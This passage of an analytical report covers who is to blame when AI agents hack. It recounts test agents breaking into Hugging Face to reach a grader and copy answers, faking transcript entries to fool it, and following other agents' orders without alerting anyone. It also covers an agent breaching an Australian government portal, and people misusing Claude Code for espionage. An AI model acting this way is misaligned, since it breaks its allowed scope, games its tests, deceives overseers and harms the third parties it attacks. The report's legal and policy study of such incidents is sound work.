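GLM-5.2's part in the defence also shows that identifying a model does not necessarily identify its operator. Someone who found a Chinese model reading attack code and stolen passwords on Hugging Face's servers that week might well have suspected the Chinese government, but the model was there because Hugging Face had downloaded it.

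### How OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own

Accounts of the case give different dates for OpenAI's discovery because it happened in stages. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own systems. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials cancelled.

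Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this reply as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event. That puts the attribution on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and four days after the public disclosure. OpenAI announced it on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its police complaint.

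Both companies had found the same three things: the credentials, the outside storage account, and the name of OpenAI's internal software server. The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because agents had picked up some Hugging Face credentials in public places where another attacker could have found them too. Even the server name proved only that an OpenAI machine was involved, since somebody could have hacked the server and used it to hide their identity. Ruling this out took OpenAI's internal records, which Hugging Face could not see.

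OpenAI could have made the connection sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Agents had used improvised message boards during training in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an agent probing the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic took the server down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and allowed the tests to restart on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand at the time what the message board meant.

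If a government had called OpenAI on 17 July to ask whether it was responsible for the attack, OpenAI would probably have honestly said no. A denial from an operator, even a cooperative one, is weak evidence until someone has searched the records.

### What the transcripts showed

The transcripts make it fairly clear which models took part. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form. OpenAI called the research model a pre-release model in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August the company described it as a prototype that it had never intended to release.

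A later episode shows how easily investigators could confuse one model with another. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a third OpenAI model came across keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the software server, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator whose only evidence was those tools would have concluded that the original intruder was back.

The evidence about the agents' instructions is very clear. The instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw against one assigned target, and warned that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. The agents understood this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few had ethical doubts and limited what they did, and at least one declined to take part, but most carried on. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting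 a human, and none that alerted one.

By the time of the attack, many agents were taking orders from other agents. Of 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 25 cited an assignment as one of their reasons. These orders came from neither the operator nor an adversary, so the attack still counts as uninstructed under the US agencies' definition. However, the board offered no reliable way to check who had written a message, and the agents themselves worried about impostors. On 13 July some began signing their messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429 in all. An outsider who got onto such a board could have steered hundreds of agents without changing their instructions.

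It is very unlikely that a hidden commander directed the agents. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimate that the agents whose transcripts they held produced well over 95% of the relevant activity.

As for motive, 97 of the same 100 agents wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. When an AI model sorted the agents by their main reason, about 60% were after the grader and 30% were after solutions and records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers to copy. This difference matters for training models but hardly for attribution, because either way the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the analysis by Hugging Face, the victim, gave a compatible account. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent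 "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

### How far to trust the records

The agents had tried to falsify these same transcripts to fool the grader, and found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returns "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials like this. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but they point out that they were less likely to notice better forgeries.

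I am less worried about this than the percentage might suggest, partly because the agents altered the record of their actions but not their written reasoning, which is where the evidence on motive comes from. Faking an entry at OpenAI also doesn't change the logs at Hugging Face, so a large forgery would have made the two sets of records inconsistent. Neither protection is permanent, and a system that wanted to deceive human investigators could write misleading reasoning too.

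The investigators also had far more transcripts than they could read. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so the investigators had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that took the humans some time to catch, and its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agent being studied. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no outright lies in the analyses but say they can't rule them out.

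Finally, OpenAI supplied all the material. It set the period under review, agreed the questions with the investigators, assembled the transcripts, and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They say that OpenAI was forthcoming and made no important redactions beyond those they marked. This seems to me adequate when the victim, the operator and the outside reviewers agree. It would be much less adequate for a hostile government that suspected OpenAI of covering up an American operation. That government could use Hugging Face's logs to see what the agents did, but it would have to rely on OpenAI's own files for the claim that nobody had ordered it.

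### Attacks that people directed through agents

Most attacks that seem to come from an AI agent acting alone may have a person behind them. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and named GTG-1002. According to the company's report that November, the operators used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations worldwide and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

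To the victims, this campaign would have looked much like the attack on Hugging Face, with many fast, competent actions and few signs of human involvement. Anthropic could see more because the operators had to use its service, so it had their accounts and the prompts containing their orders. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but did not publish the technical evidence outsiders would need to check this.

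GTG-1002 also shows how a genuine transcript can mislead. The orders in the transcript were real, but the operators had falsely told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. An investigator with only the transcript would have read about an authorised exercise.

The July 2026 operation against Taiwan that the security company Dream reported belongs in the same group, because people directed the agents. It took place in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. Officials looking at both would have had very little precedent for telling a directed attack from an undirected one, and the use of agents would not have helped them.

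The activity traced to Tencent, the Chinese technology company, is harder to classify because the attribution is disputed. Tencent develops AI models and also rents out computers through its cloud business, so a trace that ends at Tencent may have identified its computers, its model, its staff or one of its customers. Only a trace to staff or a customer would show who operated the agents, and even that would not show that the Chinese government had requested the activity.

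### Weighing the signs

Until officials have the operator's records, they have to judge from behaviour. They can use Bayes' rule to do this consistently. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true (the likelihood), and divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 100%.

Suppose an intruder works at machine speed, takes mostly material about AI tests, demands nothing and leaves its working logs on a stranger's machine. Before considering these signs, an analyst gives a 60% chance to a state, 35% to criminals and 5% to an agent that nobody instructed. She estimates that the signs would appear in 1% of operations by states, 2% of those by criminals and 50% of those by uninstructed agents. All these numbers are invented for illustration. Multiplying each starting chance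 by the matching estimate gives 0.006, 0.007 and 0.025, which add up to 0.038. The chance that the intruder is an uninstructed agent is therefore 0.025 / 0.038, or about 66%.

The result depends on the assumption that a state would rarely produce such signs. A state that wanted to hide could produce them deliberately. If the analyst raises that likelihood from 0.01 to 0.2 and changes nothing else, the answer turns around:

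| Explanation | Before the evidence | Likelihood | After | Likelihood if a state could imitate the signs | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state ordered it | 60% | 0.01 | 16% | 0.2 | 79% |
| Criminals ordered it | 35% | 0.02 | 18% | 0.02 | 5% |
| Nobody instructed it | 5% | 0.5 | 66% | 0.5 | 16% |

A much smaller change would also matter. A likelihood of 0.03 for a state would reduce the chance of an uninstructed agent to 50%. Nobody can measure that likelihood to within a couple of percentage points, and it has probably risen since August, because the published reports describe in detail how uninstructed agents behave and include samples of their messages. If an analyst's conclusion would change within her range of uncertainty, she should report that, and the government should plan for both possibilities.

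Investigators also need a broad list of possible explanations, because evidence cannot raise the probability of one they have left out. Hugging Face's two guesses in July did not include a developer's own test. A fuller list would also need mixed cases, such as a state's AI agent that goes beyond its orders.

Records from the operator can provide strong evidence that nobody ordered an attack, which the agent's behaviour alone can't. Suppose the analyst accepts the more pessimistic figures, and a developer then comes forward with internal logs that match the victim's. She thinks this is 90% likely if the agent was the developer's and had no instructions, and only 1% likely otherwise. Her estimate of the chance that nobody ordered the attack rises from 16% to about 95%. Something like this happened on 20 July, when two companies on friendly terms compared their findings.

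It might not work between rival states. Schneier on Security concludes that there would have been an international crisis if the agents had run on a Chinese company's model. The company might have come forward with the same kind of logs, just as OpenAI did. But a government that had ordered the attack could tell a company under its influence to claim an accident and produce logs to match. If the analyst thinks a state behind the attack would manage this half the time, the same evidence raises her estimate from 16% to only about 27%. To raise it further, she would need records that the suspected state could not have written, such as those from the victim, cloud companies in other countries and the banks that handled the payments.

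## Deciding whether a state is responsible

Investigators may trace an attack to a laboratory in California, or even to a government's own computers, and still not know whether any state is legally responsible. The Sino-European Expert Working Group's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) separates technical and political attribution from legal attribution, and only legal attribution can establish that a state has broken international law. Without it, an injured state cannot lawfully use some of its strongest peaceful responses, such as suspending a treaty obligation it owes to the state at fault.

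Lawyers take the tests from the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission. The Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains the reasoning and past cases behind each article. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding customary law. A state is responsible only if an act or failure to act counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes.

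A state is not responsible for what private people and companies do merely because they are its citizens or work on its territory. An injured state must therefore find another link between the government and the attack.

### Four links to a state

Article 4 covers state organs, including ministries, courts, police forces and armies. Anything an organ does in its official capacity is the state's act, however junior the official.

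Under Article 7, a state is still responsible when one of its organs exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. The leading example is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible even though the officers had exceeded their powers, because they acted under cover of their status and used means the state had given them.

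Article 8 covers private people who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set the standard in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had funded and supported the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. In the Tadić case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control" of an armed group. In 2007, the International Court of Justice declined to use that test for state responsibility, so effective control remains the usual standard.

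Finally, under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own, though verbal approval alone is not enough. The militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not acting for Iran at first, but their occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini had announced that it would continue and other Iranian authorities had complied.

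Article 8 refers to "a person or group of persons", and software is neither. The usual solution is to treat an AI agent as a tool and ask who set it running and in what capacity. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* argues that the core legal issues are then the same as for other cyber operations, although unpredictable effects make a breach more likely. Some legal writers would instead treat fully autonomous weapons as if they were state organs. The two approaches give much the same answer when a military runs the system, but neither helps much with a system that nobody is running.

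### A military agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose an army sends an AI agent to spy on an enemy's network, and the agent then disables a port in a neutral country. The army is an organ of the state and deployed the agent officially, so under Article 7 the state cannot escape responsibility by showing that the agent exceeded its orders. The same would apply to the kind of agent the US Army seeks through ECHOTRIBBLE.

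The state might reply that the agent had malfunctioned and nobody could stop it. Article 23 excuses a breach caused by an irresistible force or an unforeseen event that was beyond the state's control and made compliance impossible. But the excuse fails if the state helped cause the situation or had accepted the risk of it. A government that released an agent designed to work with little human oversight would have trouble showing that it had done neither.

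A state would gain little by showing that nobody meant any harm, because most obligations do not depend on intent. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law is moving further away from intent, and that courts should judge AI-driven cyber operations by their effects, their causes and what was reasonably foreseeable. This approach suits actions an AI system takes without instructions, where investigators may find no human intention. What is foreseeable also changes with experience. Before July 2026, a government could have said it never expected an AI agent to attack third parties while taking a test, but it could hardly say so credibly now.

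An agent belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute has already tried to plant malware in a real open-source program. The attempt was probably attributable to the UK under Articles 4 and 7, because the institute is part of a government department. It is much less clear whether the UK broke an obligation, because the attempt failed and states disagree about whether tampering with computers abroad is unlawful in itself. France says that entering its systems without permission can violate its sovereignty, while the UK denies that a separate rule on sovereignty exists for cyberspace.

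### A private laboratory's agent

Governments subsidise AI companies and buy their products, and some own shares in them, but none of this makes a state responsible for what a company's agent does. The contras depended on American support far more than most AI laboratories depend on any government, and even that did not make the United States responsible for the contras' acts. The International Law Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company was exercising governmental powers or the state used its ownership to bring about the act. A rival government may well suspect that a Chinese or American laboratory does what its own government wants, but the rival would still have to prove that government's link to the particular attack.

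Contract work is harder to judge. An intelligence agency might hire a laboratory to test the defences of its own country's power grid, and the laboratory's AI agent might break into a foreign electricity company. The agency's instructions were lawful, and a state does not generally assume the risk that a contractor will carry out lawful instructions unlawfully. A tribunal would ask whether the break-in was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the agency's staff had effective control of the operation, the state would be responsible even if the agent had ignored their instructions.

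This gives governments some reason to keep their distance from a laboratory's operations. It may also discourage them from supervising safety, though it shouldn't, because inspecting a laboratory is not the same as directing its agents.

A government could also become responsible by adopting the attack. If it learned of the break-in and told the laboratory to leave the agent in place and hand over the files, the intrusion would become the state's own act from that point at the latest. A state can accept responsibility even for something it tried to prevent and regrets, so a minister who apologises for a domestic company's agent should make clear whether the apology expresses sympathy or accepts liability.

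### A copy that no one operates

Now suppose that an agent running on an open-weight model has copied itself onto hijacked servers in a dozen countries, and the person who first started it lost control months ago. No organ released it, nobody is giving it orders and no government has adopted what it does. None of the four links leads to a state. (If the copy descended from a military's agent, the army's decision to release the original would still connect it to that state.)

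An injured state can then only argue that some government failed to act when it should have. The International Law Commission gives the example of private people seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. In the same way, a government that knew a copy of the AI was attacking foreign hospitals from a data centre in its capital and did nothing might be responsible for its inaction, but not for the attack.

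This argument relies on a duty of due diligence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, treats it as binding. Under the manual, a state must take feasible measures to stop a cyber operation from its territory that affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. Most of the experts thought the duty also applies when a state did not know about the operation but should have, but they did not think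 a state had to monitor its networks for such operations.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan also regard the duty as binding. The United States, the UK, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that any such rule has yet become law for cyberspace. The UK argues that UN members agreed only to a voluntary norm in 2015, and would not have needed to call it voluntary if the duty already bound them. The United States, which has most of the leading AI laboratories, therefore does not accept the duty that an injured state would most want to invoke.

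Even countries that take the duty seriously may have described it in a way that leaves out rogue AI. The UN norm covers the use of a state's territory for "internationally wrongful acts", as does Australia's published position. Strictly speaking, a break-in by an AI agent that no state directed is not such an act, because private conduct doesn't normally breach international law. The Tallinn experts avoided this gap by asking whether the operation affects the victim state's rights, whoever carries it out.

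The knowledge requirement is hard to meet in practice because most governments hosting a copy will not know about it until somebody tells them. The victim therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to send every host government the addresses of the infected machines, since a government that has received the list can no longer claim ignorance. But a poor country that lacks the skills to remove the copy does not breach the duty by leaving it in place.

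*Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones* (2026) argues that judging a system over its whole life, from design through deployment to use, could strengthen both attribution and responsibility for omissions. Applied to private AI, this approach might make a government responsible for letting a developer run dangerous agents without basic safeguards, even if the government knew nothing of any particular attack. It would fill much of the gap, but only by reviving the general duty of prevention that the Tallinn experts were unwilling to recognise.

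Little other scholarship addresses a copy without an operator. According to *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, most debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, and even there state responsibility is relatively unexplored. The nearest civilian comparison is cyber proxies, the criminal gangs and other groups that carry out operations on a state's behalf. Chatham House (2026) finds important limits on international law's ability to constrain and punish them. A rogue copy would be even harder to deal with, because it has no sponsor to pressure and no members to prosecute.

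### What the injured state may do

An injured state doesn't have to prove that any state was responsible before it protests or retaliates in ways that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or excluding a foreign company from government contracts.

If the injured state can prove that another state is responsible, it may demand that the responsible state stop the wrongful conduct and repair the damage. Article 39 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility takes account of the injured state's own negligence, so a state that ignored a known weakness in its software might recover less.

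If the responsible state refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, temporarily breaking one of its own obligations to that state to make it comply. It might suspend an agreement on sharing data. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* normally require the injured state to first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, but they allow urgent measures to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end once the other state complies. If the injured state takes them against a state that was not responsible, it violates international law itself.

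The dispute over whether due diligence is a binding duty matters most when a state wants to justify a countermeasure. Suppose Australia wants to erase a copy of a rogue AI from a hijacked server in a country that has ignored its requests for help. If due diligence binds that country, its inaction is a breach, and Australia may be able to justify entering the server as a countermeasure. Otherwise, the inaction is not a wrongful act, and Australia cannot use that justification.

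Australia could then plead necessity under Article 25, which does not require anyone to have done wrong. The closest precedent is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967 and threatened the English coast. Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil after other remedies had failed, and no country protested. As with a rogue copy, the danger came from private property that its owners could no longer control. But the tanker was in international waters, whereas almost every server is on some country's territory.

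The conditions for pleading necessity are strict. The evidence must establish, not merely suggest, a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest. The action must be the only way to prevent that peril, so Australia could not plead necessity just because asking the host government was slower or more expensive. But asking might not be a real alternative if the copy could reproduce within an hour and the host needed a week to get a court order. The action must also not seriously damage an essential interest of the host country, which might rule out wiping a machine that also ran a hospital. Even if the plea succeeds, Australia might still have to pay for the damage.

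A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. This rule would probably exclude a government whose own military agent had escaped, but it is less clear whether it would exclude one that had merely declined to regulate the laboratory responsible. The Tallinn experts thought that a state could plead necessity even when it did not know who was behind a cyber operation, so the plea would be especially useful during an attack by an unidentified agent.

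Necessity is not meant to excuse military force. A state would need to justify force as self-defence, which the UN Charter permits in response to an "armed attack". Many governments accept that a cyber operation can qualify if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack, such as widespread deaths or destruction. Stealing files would not meet that standard. Even a deadly malfunction might not qualify, because in the Oil Platforms case of 2003 the International Court of Justice considered whether the alleged attacks had been aimed specifically at the United States.

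Self-defence is more controversial when the attacker is not a state. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship that private citizens were using to supply rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain must show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". More recently, the United States and Australia justified attacking Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent by arguing that the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the group. Mexico, Brazil and other countries object to this doctrine because it lets a state use force in a country that has not attacked it.

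Both sides in this argument have armed groups in mind, and it is uncertain whether a program without an operator can commit an armed attack. If the doctrine did apply, it would also have odd results. A host government that cannot remove a rogue copy probably lacks technicians, so the victim state would solve the problem more cheaply by sending technicians than by sending aircraft. Sending technicians, however, would weaken its claim that force was necessary.

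### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Australia has faced a real but much milder case. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending as part of a test. It broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. This may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order.

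| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to obtain non-public data from another health agency, the agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email almost 36 hours later |
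| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States. On 15 September, Services Australia also notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

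The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company reported the breach about four weeks after discovering it, and told the government that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

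On these facts, Australia has no obvious claim against the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that the US government ordered the break-in, controlled it or adopted it afterwards. A due diligence claim would also be weak, because the intrusion ended long before OpenAI noticed it and the known consequences were minor. Australia could not take countermeasures without a responsible state, and by September there was no imminent danger to support a plea of necessity.

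The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, therefore had good reason to tell Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of Australia's "extreme concern" and to criticise both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail reports that he also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. That was a fair question, because Australia might still not know about the intrusion if OpenAI hadn't reviewed its old runs.

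The government otherwise treated the breach as a matter for Australian law. According to ITPro, it set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, whether to refer the case to the police and whether existing law was adequate for AI. A prosecution could be difficult because the basic federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did. Prosecutors could instead try to show that the company itself had authorised or tolerated such behaviour, but much of the evidence would be in the United States.

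The breach has strengthened the government's case for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027, according to Information Age. Such a law could require developers to notify victims within a fixed time and through a monitored channel. The law of state responsibility imposes neither requirement on private companies.

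## Acting before the attacker is known

Australia could take months over the Medicare breach because the intrusion had ended long before the government heard of it, but a government whose water and power are failing has to act within hours. It may not yet know whether the attacker is a foreign state, a criminal gang or an AI agent that nobody sent. Attributing the attack on Hugging Face took nine days, even with two friendly companies comparing records. No government has yet faced this situation with a rogue AI, so the evidence about what officials would do comes from crisis exercises, in which people play ministers and generals while a facilitator tells them how events are developing.

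### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the most relevant of these exercises four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the exercise, which is part of a series on crises that advanced AI might cause. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation from the players. They played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator chaired the meeting as the national security advisor, and an expert briefed the players. RAND's analysts then searched notes of the discussions for the judgments on which the players' decisions depended.

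The story is set in late 2025 or early 2026, in a world that has otherwise changed little. When the first turn begins, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. The players receive no information about who is responsible. Their options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

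The second turn begins a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems around the world. The agents have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

### Confronting China or working with it

In all four runs the players discussed who was behind the attack and whether China was involved, because their advice depended on the answer. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which would require the United States to respond assertively and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists might call for a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

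The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation against a rogue AI. This is the exercise's central finding. Officials who are unsure how strongly to respond to a known enemy can start with something mild and add to it, but if they don't know whether China is the enemy, even early steps towards one response make the other harder. Sending warships to Taiwan would make China less willing to share data about its infected networks. Giving China a list of the American systems that had failed would help it contain a rogue AI, but if China had carried out the attack, the list would help it plan the next one.

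The choice is probably less strict than the players thought. They also asked for flexible ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, and in all four runs they wanted international cooperation that included China, with a back channel set up in advance. A government can deter a rival and talk to it at the same time, as the US did in 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters during the naval blockade of Cuba. But exchanging letters is much easier than giving a rival's engineers access to your networks, so the finding still holds when both responses are carried out in full.

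### Measures worth taking either way

The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever had attacked, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses. The players proposed strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

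"No-regret" measures can still do harm. Isolating a data centre cuts off its legitimate customers as well as the attacker. A plan to neutralise vehicles takes little effort to write, but carrying it out would strand the people who rely on them. The players knew that emergency steps would have economic side effects and asked for estimates of them.

A good no-regret measure should also be worth taking if nobody has attacked. During the FAA outage of November 2026, the agency blocked the two stations that were sending bad data before anyone had explained the fault. Blocking them was the right response to what turned out to be a botched installation, and it would also have been reasonable against an intruder.

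Officials might find it hard to stop at such measures. The players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and more disruptive preventive measures. But in every run, they doubted the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown even if the president ordered one. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors.

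Smith and colleagues list the capabilities and plans that the players wanted and thought the government lacked:

| Missing capability or plan | Purpose | Runs in which players raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown | Switch off the riskiest machines and infrastructure, with help from the companies that make and run them | All four |
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Find out whose agent it is, how it works and whether the attack was an accident | All four |
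| Means of counterattack | Fight the rogue AI, by steps that range from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons | All four |
| Backup systems | Restore finance, food supply and health care | All four |
| Diplomatic plans and a back channel to China | Coordinate with other governments within days | All four |
| Continuity of AI research | Keep developing AI for cyber defence during the attack | All four |
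| Public messaging | Prevent panic and tell people how to help | Two |
| Trusted communications | Reach companies and allies if the AI has compromised ordinary networks | One |
| Options for deterrence | Discourage other states from exploiting the crisis | Not stated |
| Rules of engagement | Decide in advance how forces may act against an AI | Not stated |

Several of these would be useful in any large cyberattack. Analysing AI models is more specialised, and the players pointed out that most people who can do it work for private companies. The government would also need the owners of affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing. Evidence was similarly divided at Hugging Face, where the victim and the developer each held half of it.

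Players disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

### How far to trust the exercise

Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only 17 were current or former officials, seven of them at the level of a principal. The fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while the third had 11 analysts and one official. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so any difference between two groups' advice could have come from the participants or from the changes to the scenario.

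RAND chose the analysts because they were familiar with AI, and many of the officials because their work involved it. A real cabinet would probably take longer to accept that an AI might have acted alone.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that small samples and uncontrolled variables are normal in war gaming, and that games give players a strong bias towards action. Players in a two-hour meeting are there to recommend something, whereas a real committee can adjourn. But this bias doesn't always produce aggression. In five of six earlier war games described by the Council on Foreign Relations, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had done serious damage. Players repeatedly said they feared escalation.

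Smith and colleagues deliberately wrote loss of control into the scenario, so the culprit's identity is not evidence of how likely such an attack is. They also told the players definitively who was responsible after one week. Real officials might have only a probability by then, and still face the hardest part of the decision. Earlier exercises on cyberattacks often avoided this uncertainty altogether. The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes a game in which players were told who was behind every attack, and acknowledges that this made the game less realistic.

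Nobody played China or the rogue AI. The American players could assume that China would cooperate without hearing its reply, and the AI could not adapt to what they did. Some other games have a live opponent. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a player describes playing a rogue AI in a game based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Human opponents can find holes in a plan, but they are also guessing how an AI would behave.

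These weaknesses make the exercise poor evidence of what an American cabinet would do, but it is better evidence that confronting China and cooperating with it would conflict, because readers can check that reasoning. Smith and colleagues suggest that future games might let players attribute the attack quickly, which would test whether faster answers change their decisions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, but they used five different scenarios and so do not repeat this one.

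### Other exercises with human players

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players started with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, and then saw signs of foreign interference and of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. RAND's players had instead started with an apparent attack and then learned that an AI was responsible. Some of the institute's players also played China, which nobody did at RAND.

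Officials could be misled in either direction. After an accident, for example, signs of foreign interference might persuade them that an enemy had planned it, when a foreign intelligence service had merely taken advantage of it. The institute published only a short account, which does not say what the teams decided. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all.

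Three war games by the research institute CSIS provide more detail about how people argue when the attacker is uncertain. None of them involved a rogue AI. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, put experts from government, industry and research in the roles of cabinet members after a deadly cyberattack on the United States:

| Suspect | Attack | Confidence in attribution | How the players reacted |
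|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackout, a few indirect deaths | Very low | Split over whether to act before they had proof |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago, thousands ill and some dead | Low | Mostly discussed Taiwan, which China was about to invade |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam, thousands dead | High | Called at once for military strikes |

Support for using force rose with confidence in the attribution, but the death toll rose too, and Iran is much weaker than Russia or China. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that the games therefore cannot show how much attribution mattered by itself. They hope to run more games that vary one factor at a time.

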